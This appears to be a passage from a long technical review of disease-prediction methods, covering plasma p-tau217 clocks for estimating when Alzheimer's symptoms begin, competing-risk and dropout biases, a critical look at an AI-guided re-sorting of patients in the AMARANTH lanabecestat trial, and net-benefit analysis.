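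ALS often takes a year or more to diagnose, as the ENCALS data showed, so part of this warning period falls after the first symptoms. A rise in NfL two years before diagnosis may therefore come only a few months before the first weakness.

Sporadic ALS is also too rare for NfL to work as a screening test. If 1 in 10,000 healthy adults will develop it in the next two years, a test that flags the highest 5% of NfL levels would flag about 500 of every 10,000 people tested, at most one of whom would develop ALS in that time. Alzheimer's disease is far more common, and researchers have begun to use blood proteins to estimate when its symptoms will start in people without a known mutation.

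## Blood-test clocks for the onset of Alzheimer's symptoms

In people developing Alzheimer's disease, blood levels of a protein called p-tau217 rise for years before memory fails. In *Predicting onset of symptomatic Alzheimerʼs disease with plasma p-tau217 clocks*, Petersen, Milà-Alomà and colleagues (2026) used this rise to estimate, from a single blood sample, the age at which symptoms will begin. They call their method a clock because it converts a protein level into the number of years since the test first turned positive.

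For the 60-year-old whose mother had dementia, the clock comes closer to answering her question than a scan classifier or a brain-age gap does. However, its published error applies only to people who went on to develop symptoms, and she does not know whether she will.

### From a protein level to a number of years

Tau is a protein in nerve cells. In Alzheimer's disease, more of it carries a phosphate group at position 217, and some of this altered tau reaches the blood. Petersen and colleagues measured %p-tau217, the amount of tau with this phosphate group divided by the amount without it, times 100. Kidney disease and obesity can change the amounts of both forms of tau in the blood, and the ratio limits this effect.

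The researchers counted a result above 4.06% as positive. They chose this threshold to match 20 on the Centiloid scale, which measures amyloid on a PET scan. Healthy young adults typically score 0 on this scale, and people with Alzheimer's dementia typically score 100.

Nobody has taken regular blood samples from the same people for the whole 20 years of the disease, so the researchers combined many shorter records. They used 258 people from the Knight Alzheimer's Disease Research Center in St. Louis, with a median of 6.5 years between first and last samples, and 345 from ADNI, with a median of 4.5 years. For each person, they estimated how fast %p-tau217 was changing and its level halfway through the record. They then fitted a smooth curve r(x), the average yearly rise at each level x. The time it takes to get from the threshold to level x is

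t(x) = ∫ du / r(u), for u from 4.06 to x

Suppose the level rises by 0.25 points a year between 4.06% and 5.06%, and by 0.5 points a year between 5.06% and 6.06%. The first rise takes four years and the second takes two, so someone with a reading of 6.06% has been positive for about six years. Subtracting those six years from her current age gives her estimated age at positivity. The researchers also built clocks with a second method, which adds up many small steps instead of integrating a fitted curve, and the two methods gave similar ages.

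These clocks work only if people follow roughly the same curve and differ mainly in when they start. *Novel avenues of tau research* describes earlier studies in which amyloid built up slowly and unpredictably at very low levels, then at a more consistent rate once it had passed a threshold. Petersen and colleagues found reasonably consistent changes in %p-tau217 only between 1.06% and 10.45%, and their clocks cannot be used outside that range.

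The lower limit matters for healthy people. According to Petersen and colleagues' supplementary tables, the 506 Knight volunteers with repeated samples had a median age of 68 and a median first reading of 0.96%, so more than half started below the clock's range. The 60-year-old would probably have a low reading too. It would suggest she is unlikely to develop Alzheimer's symptoms for many years, but it could not be used to estimate when they would start.

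The training objective at this stage is to describe how %p-tau217 changes, and the fit uses no information about symptoms. To check the clocks, the researchers compared the estimated age at positivity with the age at which people's tests were observed to turn positive. The estimates explained between 51% and 82% of the variation. This is good evidence that the clocks can estimate when a person's blood test turned positive, but it does not test whether they can estimate when symptoms will begin.

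The disease also starts before the blood test turns positive. *Characterizing the onset and progression of Alzheimer's pathologies* built a separate p-tau217 clock and found that amyloid scans turned positive about four years before the blood test on average. Among people who were positive on both, time since the blood test turned positive predicted cognitive decline better than time since the scan turned positive.

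### From a positive test to the first symptoms

The researchers used the clinical outcome only in the second stage, when they related the age at positivity to the age at first symptoms. They dated onset to the first visit at which a previously unimpaired person scored above zero on a standard dementia rating and had symptoms typical of Alzheimer's disease. The person also had to be impaired at the last visit. In the published peer review file, one reviewer objected that this is the date someone first crosses a diagnostic threshold, and that symptoms may begin years earlier.

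With the first clock method, 59 people in the Knight cohort and 20 in ADNI met the definition. For the Knight cohort, the fitted line was

age at onset = 37.41 + 0.61 × age at positivity

Across both cohorts and both clock methods, age at positivity explained 34% to 61% of the variation in age at onset (adjusted R² of 0.337 to 0.612). The median absolute error was 3.0 to 3.7 years. The error hardly increased when the researchers fitted the model in one cohort and tested it in the other, which is reassuring given the small samples.

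The spread of onset ages in the Knight cohort implies that guessing the average onset age for everyone would have had a median error of about 4.6 years. In ADNI, the same guess would have been wrong by about 3.8 years, and the clock's error was less than a year smaller.

Some of the association may also come from how the researchers set up the analysis. The estimated age at positivity is a person's age when she gave blood minus the clock's reading, so it partly reflects that age. The researchers also excluded people whose symptoms began before their estimated positivity, reasoning that something other than Alzheimer's had probably caused those symptoms. This is medically sensible, but it strengthens the correlation, because someone with an estimated positivity at 80 could be included only if her symptoms began after 80.

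Petersen and colleagues built clocks for five other blood measures in ADNI and took the results as a sign that the approach generalises. The evidence is mixed. A ratio of p-tau217 to amyloid explained 28% of the variation in onset age with one clock method and 58% with the other. Three of the four tests that measured only the concentration of p-tau217 explained less than 10% with the first method and 21% to 30% with the second. These figures are very uncertain because so few people developed symptoms, but an estimate clearly depends on the test and the method used.

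### One person's estimate

Petersen and colleagues give the example of an 80-year-old with a %p-tau217 of 7.06%. In the Knight clock, this level corresponds to 8.8 years since positivity, so she became positive at about age 71.2. The fitted line then predicts that her symptoms will begin at age 37.41 + 0.61 × 71.2 = 80.8, about ten months from now.

The line has a residual standard error of 4.36 years, which gives a 95% range of roughly 72 to 90 for her age at onset. But she is 80 and still well, so her doctor has to rule out the ages she has already passed and rescale the probabilities for the rest, as for the Huntington's carriers. If the errors follow a normal distribution and she does develop symptoms, the chance that they begin by age 83.3 is 50%, and by 89 it is 95%.

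The blood test also adds uncertainty. Between 4.06% and 7.06%, the level rises by an average of 0.34 points a year, so a reading that is wrong by one point shifts the estimated age at positivity by about three years. The shift is larger where the level rises more slowly, because the clock divides by the rate of change. The reviewer said that measurement noise makes the method least reliable in people who have only just crossed the threshold. Researchers would most like to treat these people early. The study's researchers replied that the clocks performed well over much of the range found in people without symptoms.

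### When symptoms begin and whether they begin

The estimate of 80.8 comes from a line fitted only to people who developed symptoms. Petersen and colleagues also fitted a Cox model to everyone in the Knight cohort who was unimpaired at the start, and censored those still well at their last visit. This model gives much longer times to symptom onset.

| Age when the test turned positive | Median time to symptoms, everyone unimpaired at the start | Predicted time, only people who developed symptoms |
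|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20.5 years | 14.0 years |
| 80 | 11.4 years | 6.2 years |

Both columns use the same blood test and clock. The times differ by five to six and a half years, mainly because the right-hand column, like the older Huntington's formulas, leaves out people who had not developed symptoms by the end of follow-up. For the 80-year-old, who became positive at 71, linear interpolation between the two Cox figures gives a median onset age of about 86 or 87, compared with 80.8 from the regression.

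In the Knight cohort, 82 of the 686 people who were unimpaired at the start progressed over a median follow-up of about nine years. The error of three to four years comes from about 60 people who developed symptoms. It therefore measures how accurately the clock predicts when symptoms begin in people who develop them, and does not cover the roughly 600 people who stayed well.

The Cox model does address whether people develop symptoms, though its predictions are less precise than a date would imply. It ranked people by risk fairly well, with a C-index of 0.78 in the Knight cohort and 0.73 in ADNI. But a model with a good C-index can still predict the wrong times or probabilities, as the ALS models showed.

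In both columns, people who become positive later in life develop symptoms sooner afterward. Petersen and colleagues suggest that older people often have other brain disease as well, such as damaged blood vessels, so they develop symptoms with less Alzheimer's damage. Participant selection may exaggerate the pattern. Someone who became positive at 60 and joined without symptoms at 73 had already gone 13 years without them, and people who fell ill sooner could not join as unimpaired volunteers. The pattern remained when the researchers included people who were already impaired when they joined, so selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

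A larger study by Rachel Buckley and colleagues followed 2,684 unimpaired adults from six cohorts and estimated their risk of cognitive impairment directly (HealthDay, *AAIC*, 2026). Among people with more than twice the average level of p-tau217, 38% developed impairment within five years and about 78% within ten (Patient Care Online, 2026). For those just above the average, the risks over the same periods were 15% and 45% (Alzheimer's Association, 2026).

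A person with a very high result therefore still has a 62% chance of remaining unimpaired for five years. The ten-year figures are less certain because the mean follow-up was just under five years. They may also be too high because, as Medical Dialogues' *Blood Test May Predict Future Risk of Cognitive Impairment in Alzheimer's Disease* notes, the researchers did not adjust for deaths from other causes.

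### Deaths before dementia

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people from the age of 80. In the first five years, 200 develop dementia and 300 die without it, leaving 500 alive and free of dementia. For simplicity, suppose all 300 deaths occur at the end of this period. In the next five years, 150 of the 500 develop dementia. The ten-year risk of dementia is 350 in 1,000, or 35%.

The Kaplan–Meier method treats the deaths as censored. Because 80% of people avoided dementia in the first period and 70% of those still under observation avoided it in the second, the method estimates the risk as 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. The extra nine percentage points come from treating the 300 people who died as if they had lived on and developed dementia at the survivors' rate, which adds 90 cases.

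The 44% would be correct if nobody died of anything else, and it can be useful for comparing biological risk between groups. The relevant figure for an 80-year-old deciding how to spend her savings is 35%. Petersen and colleagues did not model death, so their median times to symptoms are too short as predictions for real people. The bias is largest at older ages, when many people die before symptoms would have appeared.

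Researchers at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota built a calculator that accounts for the risk of death when estimating a person's risk of MCI and of dementia, both over the next ten years and over a lifetime. It uses the person's age, sex, APOE genotype and amyloid level on a PET scan. Clifford Jack and colleagues published the analysis in *The Lancet Neurology*, using data from 5,158 cognitively unimpaired people and 700 with MCI (HealthDay, *MCI, Dementia Risks Up With Increasing Biological Severity of Alzheimer Disease*, 2025). *Absolute risk of cognitive impairment by AD amyloid stages* (Hu, 2025) describes the method as a hidden Markov model with death as a competing risk, and reports that amyloid was the strongest predictor of lifetime risk.

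The Mayo Clinic reported that the lifetime risk of both MCI and dementia was higher in women than in men, and higher in people with the ε4 form of APOE than in those without it. Women's longer lives could produce a difference between the sexes even if men and women developed dementia at the same rate at every age. In the example above, if 100 people had died in the first five years instead of 300, 700 would have been left at risk and 210 of them would have developed dementia. Fewer deaths alone would have raised the ten-year risk from 35% to 41%.

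The calculator estimates how likely the 60-year-old is to become impaired within ten years and over her lifetime, but only roughly when. The clock estimates the age at which her symptoms will begin, on the assumption that they will. The calculator also needs an amyloid scan, which is much more expensive than a blood test and harder to get.

### People who stop attending

Living participants also drop out of studies, and those whose memory is failing are often more likely to do so. Suppose 200 of 1,000 volunteers will become impaired within five years. Half of them leave before anyone notices the impairment, as do 10% of the other 800. The researchers then see 100 cases among the remaining 820 people and estimate the risk as 12% instead of 20%.

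Censoring does not correct this, because the people who leave have a much higher risk than those who stay. Lillelund and colleagues simulated this problem.

The Mayo researchers could largely avoid it because the Rochester Epidemiology Project links medical records across their area. An earlier paper from the same cohort, *Long-term associations between amyloid positron emission tomography, sex, apolipoprotein E*, describes using these records to find out whether people who had stopped attending later developed dementia or died. The records are probably less sensitive than a research examination, especially for MCI, but they include people whom most studies lose track of.

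Petersen and colleagues had no such records and acknowledge that they may have underestimated decline in the most vulnerable people. Ignoring deaths inflates the estimated risk of symptoms, but the estimate also falls when people who are declining drop out of the study. These errors partly offset each other, though there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, and their balance will vary with age.

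### Uses in trials and in the clinic

Petersen and colleagues think the clocks are ready to help prevention trials recruit people likely to develop symptoms before the trial ends. According to Buckley and colleagues' figures, a trial would need about 670 people with p-tau217 just above the average to see 100 cases of impairment in five years without treatment, but only about 260 people with very high levels. The clocks also account for age, which matters because two people with the same %p-tau217 can have very different risks over the next three to five years if one is 65 and the other 80.

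The researchers say that an error of three to four years limits the estimate's usefulness for individual patients. Their online calculator estimates age at onset from any usable combination of age and %p-tau217, but they discourage people from using it to estimate their own. WashU Medicine, where several of them work, quotes the view that "further refinement" could make such methods accurate enough for individual care. One possible refinement is to combine p-tau217 with other blood markers.

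Outside experts gave a similar assessment in Scientific American's *Alzheimer's blood tests predict what age people will be when the disease*. Corey Bolton, a neuropsychologist at Vanderbilt University, said the results were encouraging but not yet of significant clinical benefit to individual patients. Zaldy Tan, a memory specialist at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, said that three to four years on either side of the estimate is a big window for someone making decisions about retirement or money.

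How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on the decision, as it did for the Huntington's carriers. An estimate that is off by four years could still help an 80-year-old decide whether to arrange a power of attorney this year, but she could also decide that without a blood test, since the arrangement costs little and would also help if she developed another illness. Bolton suggests that people at higher risk could benefit from exercise, a healthy diet and mental or social activity, but doctors already recommend these to almost everyone. For most people, the test would be far more valuable if it led to a treatment they would not otherwise receive.

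### Does treatment before symptoms help?

Since Bron and colleagues argued against screening in 2021, doctors have begun using two antibodies that remove amyloid from the brain, lecanemab and donanemab. Both slow decline in some people with early symptoms. The American approval of lecanemab covers only MCI and mild dementia caused by Alzheimer's disease (Eisai, *FDA Approves LEQEMBI IQLIK® (lecanemab-irmb) Subcutaneous Injection as an Initiation Dose*, 2026). According to donanemab's manufacturer, neither blood tests nor amyloid scans are currently indicated for people without cognitive impairment (Eli Lilly, *Lilly to present Alzheimer's disease diagnostic and therapeutic research at AAIC 2026*, 2026).

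Two large trials are testing the drugs in people without symptoms. AHEAD 3-45 tests lecanemab in people who have amyloid in their brains, and Eisai (2024) reported that researchers had used blood tests in the study to predict who had amyloid. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 tests donanemab. On 4 September 2026, it was still testing whether early detection and treatment can delay the disease, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). In February, Scientific American reported that results from such trials were expected in the next few years. When Buckley and colleagues' study appeared in July, Mass General Brigham's *Blood Test Predicts Alzheimer's Up to a Decade Early* said that there was still no disease-modifying treatment for people who learn that they are at high risk.

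The best reason to expect early treatment to work is that patients with less advanced disease seem to do well on the drugs. Eisai and Biogen's *New Five-Year Lecanemab Data from Clarity AD Study Long-Term Extension* (2026) reports that 66% of patients with little tau in their brains had not declined on a standard dementia scale after five years of lecanemab. Among all patients treated for five years, 62% had progressed to the next stage of the disease, compared with 78% of similar people in ADNI.

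This is weak evidence that the drugs prevent symptoms. Every patient already had symptoms when treatment began. People with little tau usually decline more slowly even without a drug, so their good results do not show how much lecanemab contributed. The five-year comparison was also not randomised and is open to the selective loss described above. Of the 898 patients who started lecanemab, 351 received five years of continuous treatment, and patients who were getting worse may have been more likely to stop. Only a trial that randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo, and follows them even if they stop treatment, can settle whether the drugs prevent symptoms.

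The answer will also determine which prediction doctors need. By the threshold rule from the first section, treating someone with a 38% risk of impairment over five years is worthwhile if the benefit to a person who would become impaired is at least 1.6 times the harm to a person who would not. At a 15% risk, the benefit would have to be 5.7 times the harm. The harm includes the brain swelling and small bleeds that the drugs sometimes cause, and researchers do not yet know how large the benefit is in people without symptoms.

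If the trials show that treatment works best soon after amyloid appears, doctors might treat people as soon as a test is positive, and the expected date of symptoms would matter mainly for deciding who can safely wait. A woman who becomes amyloid-positive at 85 and has serious heart disease might not live long enough to benefit. To advise her, a doctor would need a calibrated risk of symptoms that accounts for her chance of dying first, which a clock fitted only to people who developed symptoms cannot provide.

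## Re-sorting the patients of the AMARANTH drug trial by predicted progression

AMARANTH was a trial of lanabecestat, a drug that blocks BACE1, an enzyme the brain needs to make amyloid. Lanabecestat lowered amyloid but did not slow cognitive decline, and the trial ended about 16 months early when an interim check suggested it would fail. Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, used a model to divide the participants into slow and rapid progressors. They concluded that the higher dose had slowed decline by 46% in the slow progressors. If they are right, a model trained only to forecast decline can also find the people a drug will help.

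### From two classes to an individual score

The Cambridge group's predictive prognostic model (PPM) starts with two classes of people, like the classifiers trained on Alzheimer's patients and controls. It uses three inputs: the amount of amyloid on a PET scan, the density of grey matter in the medial temporal lobe (which contains the hippocampus), and whether the person carries the ε4 form of APOE. For each class, it learns a prototype, which is a typical set of values. It also learns how to measure distance. The squared distance between a person's measurements x and a prototype w is

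d(x, w) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w)

where Λ is a table of weights for each measurement and each pair of measurements. Training moves the prototypes and adjusts Λ to minimise the sum, over all the people in the sample, of

(d₊ − d₋) / (d₊ + d₋)

Here d₊ is the distance to the prototype of the person's own class, and d₋ is the distance to the other prototype. The fraction is −1 for someone exactly at their own class's prototype, 0 for someone equally far from both, and 1 for someone exactly at the other prototype. In the fitted model, amyloid had 51% of the weight, grey matter 34% and APOE 15%.

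An ordinary classifier would now assign each new person to the nearer prototype. The PPM instead draws a line from the stable prototype to the declining one and measures how far along it the person falls. Suppose there are only two measurements, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and that the stable prototype is at (0, 0) and the declining one at (2, 1). A person at (1, 1) has a score of

(0.6 × 1 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 × 1) / (0.6 × 2² + 0.4 × 1²) = 0.57

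A person at (2, 2) has a score of 1.14. A classifier would give both people the same label because both are nearer to the declining prototype, but the second is twice as far along the line.

The researchers divided the scores into groups by relating them to how fast tau later built up in the brains of ADNI participants. They set cut-offs at the 20th and 60th percentiles of tau accumulation, then rescaled the score so that these fell at 0 and 1. People below 0 are classed as stable, those between 0 and 1 as slow progressors, and those above 1 as rapid progressors. "Slow" and "rapid" therefore describe the rate of tau accumulation rather than directly describing changes in memory or daily life.

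### What the training labels contain

Vaghari and colleagues trained the PPM on 256 people in ADNI. The 100 in the stable class had normal cognition and kept it for at least four years. Of the 156 in the declining class, 139 had MCI at the time of the scan and 17 had normal cognition. In cross-validation, the model had a balanced accuracy of 91.1% and an AUC of 0.94.

The stable and declining classes already differed in diagnosis, although the researchers consider separating them a finer distinction than the usual one between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. Nobody in the stable class had MCI, while 89% of the declining class did. Predicting decline for everyone with MCI, and stability for everyone else, would have had a balanced accuracy of about 95%. The PPM did not have access to the diagnosis, so its result is still informative about scans and genes, but it is little evidence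 of how well the model can predict who will decline among people in the same condition today.

Only 75 of the 156 people in the declining class went on to develop dementia. The other 81 had been diagnosed with dementia before the scan, but doctors had since changed the diagnosis to MCI. Vaghari and colleagues included them because they probably had fairly early Alzheimer's disease. That is a sensible way to teach a model to recognise the disease, but it makes the training objective less like forecasting, because these people's labels are based on past diagnoses.

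### A test in memory clinics

Lee, Vaghari and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and interpretable AI-guided marker for early dementia prediction*, trained another version of the model for a harder task, using 410 ADNI participants who all had MCI. Within three years, 120 of them progressed to Alzheimer's disease. This version uses two cognitive tests and grey matter density, but not amyloid or APOE, and takes its cut-offs from changes in a cognitive score instead of tau. It had an accuracy of 81.7% and an AUC of 0.84.

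The researchers then applied it to memory-clinic patients in the United Kingdom and Singapore. Only the Singapore clinics had follow-up data, for 387 people who began with normal cognition or MCI. The table shows how many progressed to Alzheimer's disease within three years.

| Risk group | Sorted by the model | Sorted by the clinic's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.5% (stable) | 3.2% (normal cognition) |
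| Middle | 18.9% (slow) | 11.8% (mild MCI) |
| Highest | 41.4% (rapid) | 30.6% (moderate MCI) |

In ordinary clinics in another country, the model separated people by risk somewhat better than the diagnosis did. This is good evidence that the approach can produce a useful prognosis, but not that the version used in AMARANTH does, because that version has different inputs and cut-offs.

The University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer’s medicines* claims that the model's predictions are three times more accurate than standard clinical assessments. The accuracies Lee and colleagues report do not show this. The full model was 81.4% accurate, compared with 74.6% for a version limited to age, education and a standard cognitive test. "Three times" may come from the hazard ratio of 3.42 between the model's score and progression to Alzheimer's disease, but a hazard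 ratio does not measure accuracy.

### What the re-analysis found

AMARANTH's participants had either MCI due to Alzheimer's disease or mild dementia, and took a placebo or 20 mg or 50 mg of lanabecestat each day. The PPM used their data from the start of the trial to classify 919 as rapid progressors, 435 as slow and only five as stable. The researchers left out the five stable patients.

They measured decline on two scales. The trial's primary outcome was ADAS-Cog13, the test that TADPOLE's teams struggled to forecast. A secondary outcome was the CDR-SOB, on which a clinician rates memory and everyday functioning in six areas. Higher scores are worse on both. The table gives the average rise over two years, adjusted for age, starting score and other differences.

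| Scale and group | Placebo | 20 mg | 50 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDR-SOB, slow progressors | 2.21 | 1.90 | 1.03 |
| CDR-SOB, rapid progressors | 2.74 | 3.04 | 2.86 |
| ADAS-Cog13, slow progressors | 9.31 | 8.36 | 7.92 |
| ADAS-Cog13, rapid progressors | 10.4 | 10.1 | 12.0 |

Slow progressors on 50 mg declined significantly less on the CDR-SOB than those on placebo (p = 0.016). The 46% figure comes from this result but is hard to reproduce. The paper reports that CDR-SOB scores rose by 33.64% on the drug and 77.13% on placebo, which would be a reduction of 56%. The adjusted averages in the table give 53%. Slow progressors on 20 mg did not differ significantly from placebo on the CDR-SOB, and neither did rapid progressors on either dose.

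### Prognosis and treatment effect

A prognosis describes how a patient will fare, here without the drug. A treatment effect is the difference the drug makes to that patient. If Y₀ is a patient's decline without the drug and Y₁ her decline with it, then for patients with measurements x,

prognosis = average of Y₀ given x

treatment effect = average of (Y₀ − Y₁) given x

Suppose three patients would decline by the following number of points over two years.

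| Patient | Without the drug | With the drug | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A perfect prognostic model would rank the three patients A, B, C, from worst prognosis to best, but the drug helps B most, then A, then C. A trial would find almost no benefit if it recruited the fastest decliners and chose A, or if it recruited the slowest and chose C.

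The threshold rule for deciding whether to treat requires both the probability of disease, p, which is a prognosis, and the benefit, B, which depends on the treatment effect. The earlier examples gave B the same value for everyone who would fall ill. Vaghari and colleagues claim that the benefit of lanabecestat varies, and that slow progressors resemble patient B.

The PPM could not have learned this in training. ADNI observes volunteers and does not randomise them to lanabecestat or a placebo, so the training data contain no information about Y₁. Even in a trial, researchers observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient, so they estimate the effect by comparing similar people in different arms. Zoe Kourtzi, who leads the Cambridge group, says in the university's article that the model can match the right patients to the right drugs. Her claim is a hypothesis about how prognosis relates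 to treatment effect. Researchers can test it with AMARANTH because chance determined who received the drug within each of the model's groups.

### How strong the evidence is

The 46% figure is based on few people. Because the trial stopped early, only 41 of the 160 slow progressors on 50 mg and 47 of the 142 on placebo had a CDR-SOB score at two years. Early stopping is less worrying than ordinary dropout, since it ended follow-up both for people who were doing well and for people who were doing badly, but groups this small can differ by chance.

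Some of the apparent benefit may come from which patients had the data needed for the re-analysis, or from differences between the statistical models, rather than from the sorting. Across the whole trial, CDR-SOB scores rose by 3.17 points on 50 mg and 3.02 on placebo, so the drug looked slightly worse than placebo. Among the 1,354 people in the re-analysis, before the model divided them, the rises were 1.97 and 2.51, so the 50 mg dose already looked better, though not significantly.

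Two groups, two doses and two scales allow eight comparisons with placebo. If the drug did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.016 or lower would be about 12%. A better test is whether the drug's effect over time differed between the slow and rapid groups, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two effects are similar. This test was significant for the CDR-SOB (p < 0.05) but not for ADAS-Cog13 (p = 0.32).

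On ADAS-Cog13, slow progressors on 50 mg declined 39% less than those on placebo, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.37). Vaghari and colleagues reply that ADAS-Cog may be less sensitive early in the disease. That is plausible, given how noisy the test is, and the result does point in the same direction. But ADAS-Cog13 was the outcome the trial's designers had chosen in advance. Welchman and Kourtzi (2025) describe the CDR-SOB as the original primary endpoint in their commentary, *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI*, but this contradicts the methods section of the re-analysis.

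The placebo group's results raise a more basic doubt. Slow progressors on placebo should have declined more slowly than rapid ones, but the two groups' CDR-SOB scores did not diverge significantly over time (p = 0.38). The slow progressors' scores even worsened more relative to baseline, by 77% compared with 70%. The groups did diverge on ADAS-Cog13. If the slow progressors on placebo happened to decline unusually fast over the two years, the drug would look more effective than it is.

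Other BACE inhibitors give little support to the AMARANTH result either. Welchman and Kourtzi note that these drugs, including verubecestat and atabecestat, lowered amyloid but were not found to help cognition. One verubecestat trial enrolled people who did not yet have dementia, in whom an early benefit ought to show. Egan and colleagues reported in 2019 that some of its measures suggested worse cognition on the drug than on placebo. This makes a large benefit from lanabecestat less likely, though it does not refute the AMARANTH result, because the selection criteria were different.

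Several of the people making the claim have a commercial interest in it. The re-analysis has seven authors, four of whom are current or former employees of AstraZeneca, which developed lanabecestat with Eli Lilly. Welchman and Kourtzi are board members of Prodromic, the company behind the technology. The University of Cambridge describes Prodromic as one of its spin-outs.

Welchman and Kourtzi accept that the analysis is post hoc, meaning that the researchers planned it after the trial had ended. They respond that the model's parameters came entirely from other data, and that it sorted patients using only measurements from before treatment. The researchers therefore could not have adjusted the groups until a benefit appeared, but they could still give most weight to the dose and scale with the best result.

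Nobody has yet replicated the finding in another trial. In *Turning failure into success*, Abbracchio and Damiani (2026) analysed a simulated dataset of 1,274 participants, with only the placebo and 20 mg arms. They call this a re-analysis of AMARANTH and also found a subgroup with slower decline, but because the data were simulated, their result is not evidence about lanabecestat.

### Stages or types of disease

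Slow and rapid progressors might have different forms of Alzheimer's disease, or they might be at different stages of the same form. Welchman and Kourtzi favour the second explanation. When the researchers scored the participants again after two years, 60% of the slow progressors on placebo had become rapid progressors, while 98.5% of the rapid progressors had stayed rapid. So many people would be unlikely to switch from one form of the disease to another, almost always in the same direction. Slow progressors also started with better cognitive scores, which the PPM had not used. Welchman and Kourtzi say that settling the question would take detailed measurements of inflammation, other brain diseases and many other markers.

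This explanation also fits the placebo results, since people at different stages need not decline at very different speeds. It would also make the treatment claim more plausible, because a drug that reduces amyloid production may help only before the damage is widespread. In AMARANTH, rapid progressors lost more amyloid on the drug than slow progressors did, but had no cognitive benefit.

Fewer slow progressors became rapid ones on lanabecestat (44% on 20 mg and 33% on 50 mg). Welchman and Kourtzi read this as a sign that lowering amyloid slows the disease, and suggest that scores like the PPM's could serve as trial endpoints. But amyloid has about half the weight in the score, and lanabecestat is designed to lower amyloid. A drug that only lowered amyloid would still keep some patients below the cut-off. To show a benefit, a trial needs an outcome that the drug cannot improve just by changing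 one of the score's inputs.

If the PPM mainly measures stage, doctors may not need it to choose patients. AMARANTH's organisers already recorded whether each participant had MCI or mild dementia, and balanced the treatment groups on that basis. Comparing lanabecestat's effect in the MCI and mild dementia groups with its effect in the PPM's groups would show how much the model adds.

### The claimed saving in trial size

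A drug that helps only some patients can fail in a mixed trial. If it prevents 1.2 points of decline in a third of patients and does nothing for the rest, the average benefit is 0.4 points, which is much harder to detect. Welchman and Kourtzi simulated a drug that worked only in slow progressors. Changes in cognition distinguished treated from untreated patients with an AUC of 0.87 when the simulated trial enrolled only slow progressors, and 0.56 when it enrolled equal numbers of stable patients, slow progressors and rapid progressors. Because the simulation assumed that the drug worked in slow progressors, it shows only how a mixed trial could miss a real benefit.

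Vaghari and colleagues calculated that a trial of 50 mg against placebo would need 82 slow progressors in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect, compared with 762 people in each group without the sorting. Welchman and Kourtzi value this 89% reduction in sample size at tens of millions of dollars or more per trial.

The calculation is based on the effect seen in the re-analysis, 0.51 standard deviations, but the true effect could be smaller. With groups of 41 and 47 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Effects noticed because they are significant in a small subgroup also tend to be overestimates. If the true effect were 0.3, the trial would need about 235 people in each group.

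Finding the patients also costs money. About a third of AMARANTH's scored participants were slow progressors, so researchers would have to score roughly 510 otherwise eligible people to enrol 164. Welchman and Kourtzi estimate that a PET scan costs $4,000 and an MRI scan $850. They suggest using cheaper blood and cognitive tests to narrow down the candidates first. A smaller trial could still be much cheaper, but the percentage saved in cost would be smaller than the percentage reduction in participants.

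### What a prospective test would require

To test the claim properly, researchers would have to fix the model, its cut-offs, the dose and the main outcome before enrolling anyone. They could then recruit only slow progressors and randomise them to the drug or a placebo. This would show whether the drug works in that group, but not whether the model had picked out the people who benefit, because rapid progressors might have benefited just as much.

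To test the model as well as the drug, a trial would have to enrol both slow and rapid progressors, randomise within each group, and compare the two treatment effects. That takes many more people. Even if the effect were 0.51 in slow progressors and zero in rapid ones, the trial would need about 650 participants with complete results to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Welchman and Kourtzi also describe adaptive designs, in which an independent committee reviews interim results and can stop enrolling a group that does not seem to respond. A cheaper first step would be to apply the unchanged model to completed trials of lecanemab or donanemab, with the analysis fixed in advance.

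In December 2025, Welchman and Kourtzi still described prospective validation as a future step. RAi, a British research programme, has funded the Prodromic team since April 2025 to develop the tool further under the name BrainHealthx. The project aims to improve early prediction and match interventions to patients. Developing the tool for clinics will not show whether its patient groups respond differently to a drug, because showing that requires a randomised comparison.

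## Putting clinical costs and calibration into training

To train the model that sorted AMARANTH's patients, Vaghari and colleagues used a loss that weights mistakes about stable and declining people equally. Few of the models in the earlier cases were trained to account for how much a wrong prediction would harm a patient. An obvious remedy is to put these clinical costs into the loss function, or to train the model for calibration as well as ranking. Researchers have tested both ideas, but mostly on heart disease, cancer, chest X-rays and general datasets rather than neurodegenerative disease. So far, training with an ordinary loss and applying the clinical costs afterwards has usually worked at least as well.

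### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how much good a prediction does once a doctor acts on it. If p is the risk at which she would act, then for n people

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

where TP is the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives. The weight p/(1 − p) comes from the threshold rule in the first section and equals the harm of needless treatment divided by the benefit of needed treatment.

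Among 1,000 people, the test flags 18 of the 20 who will fall ill and 98 who will not. At a threshold of 10%, nine false positives cancel one true positive, so the 98 false positives cancel about 11 true positives. This leaves a net benefit of about 7 per 1,000, or 0.007, which is equivalent to finding seven future patients with no false positives. The table compares the test with acting on everyone, and acting on nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

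| Threshold | Act on the test | Act on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.007 | −0.089 |
| 20% | −0.007 | −0.225 |

The highest possible net benefit equals the share of people who will fall ill, according to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, so a perfect test would score 0.020 here. The real test has a precision of 15.5%, meaning that 15.5% of the people it flags will fall ill. It becomes harmful at thresholds above 15.5%, because a doctor who requires a higher risk than that should not act on the flag.

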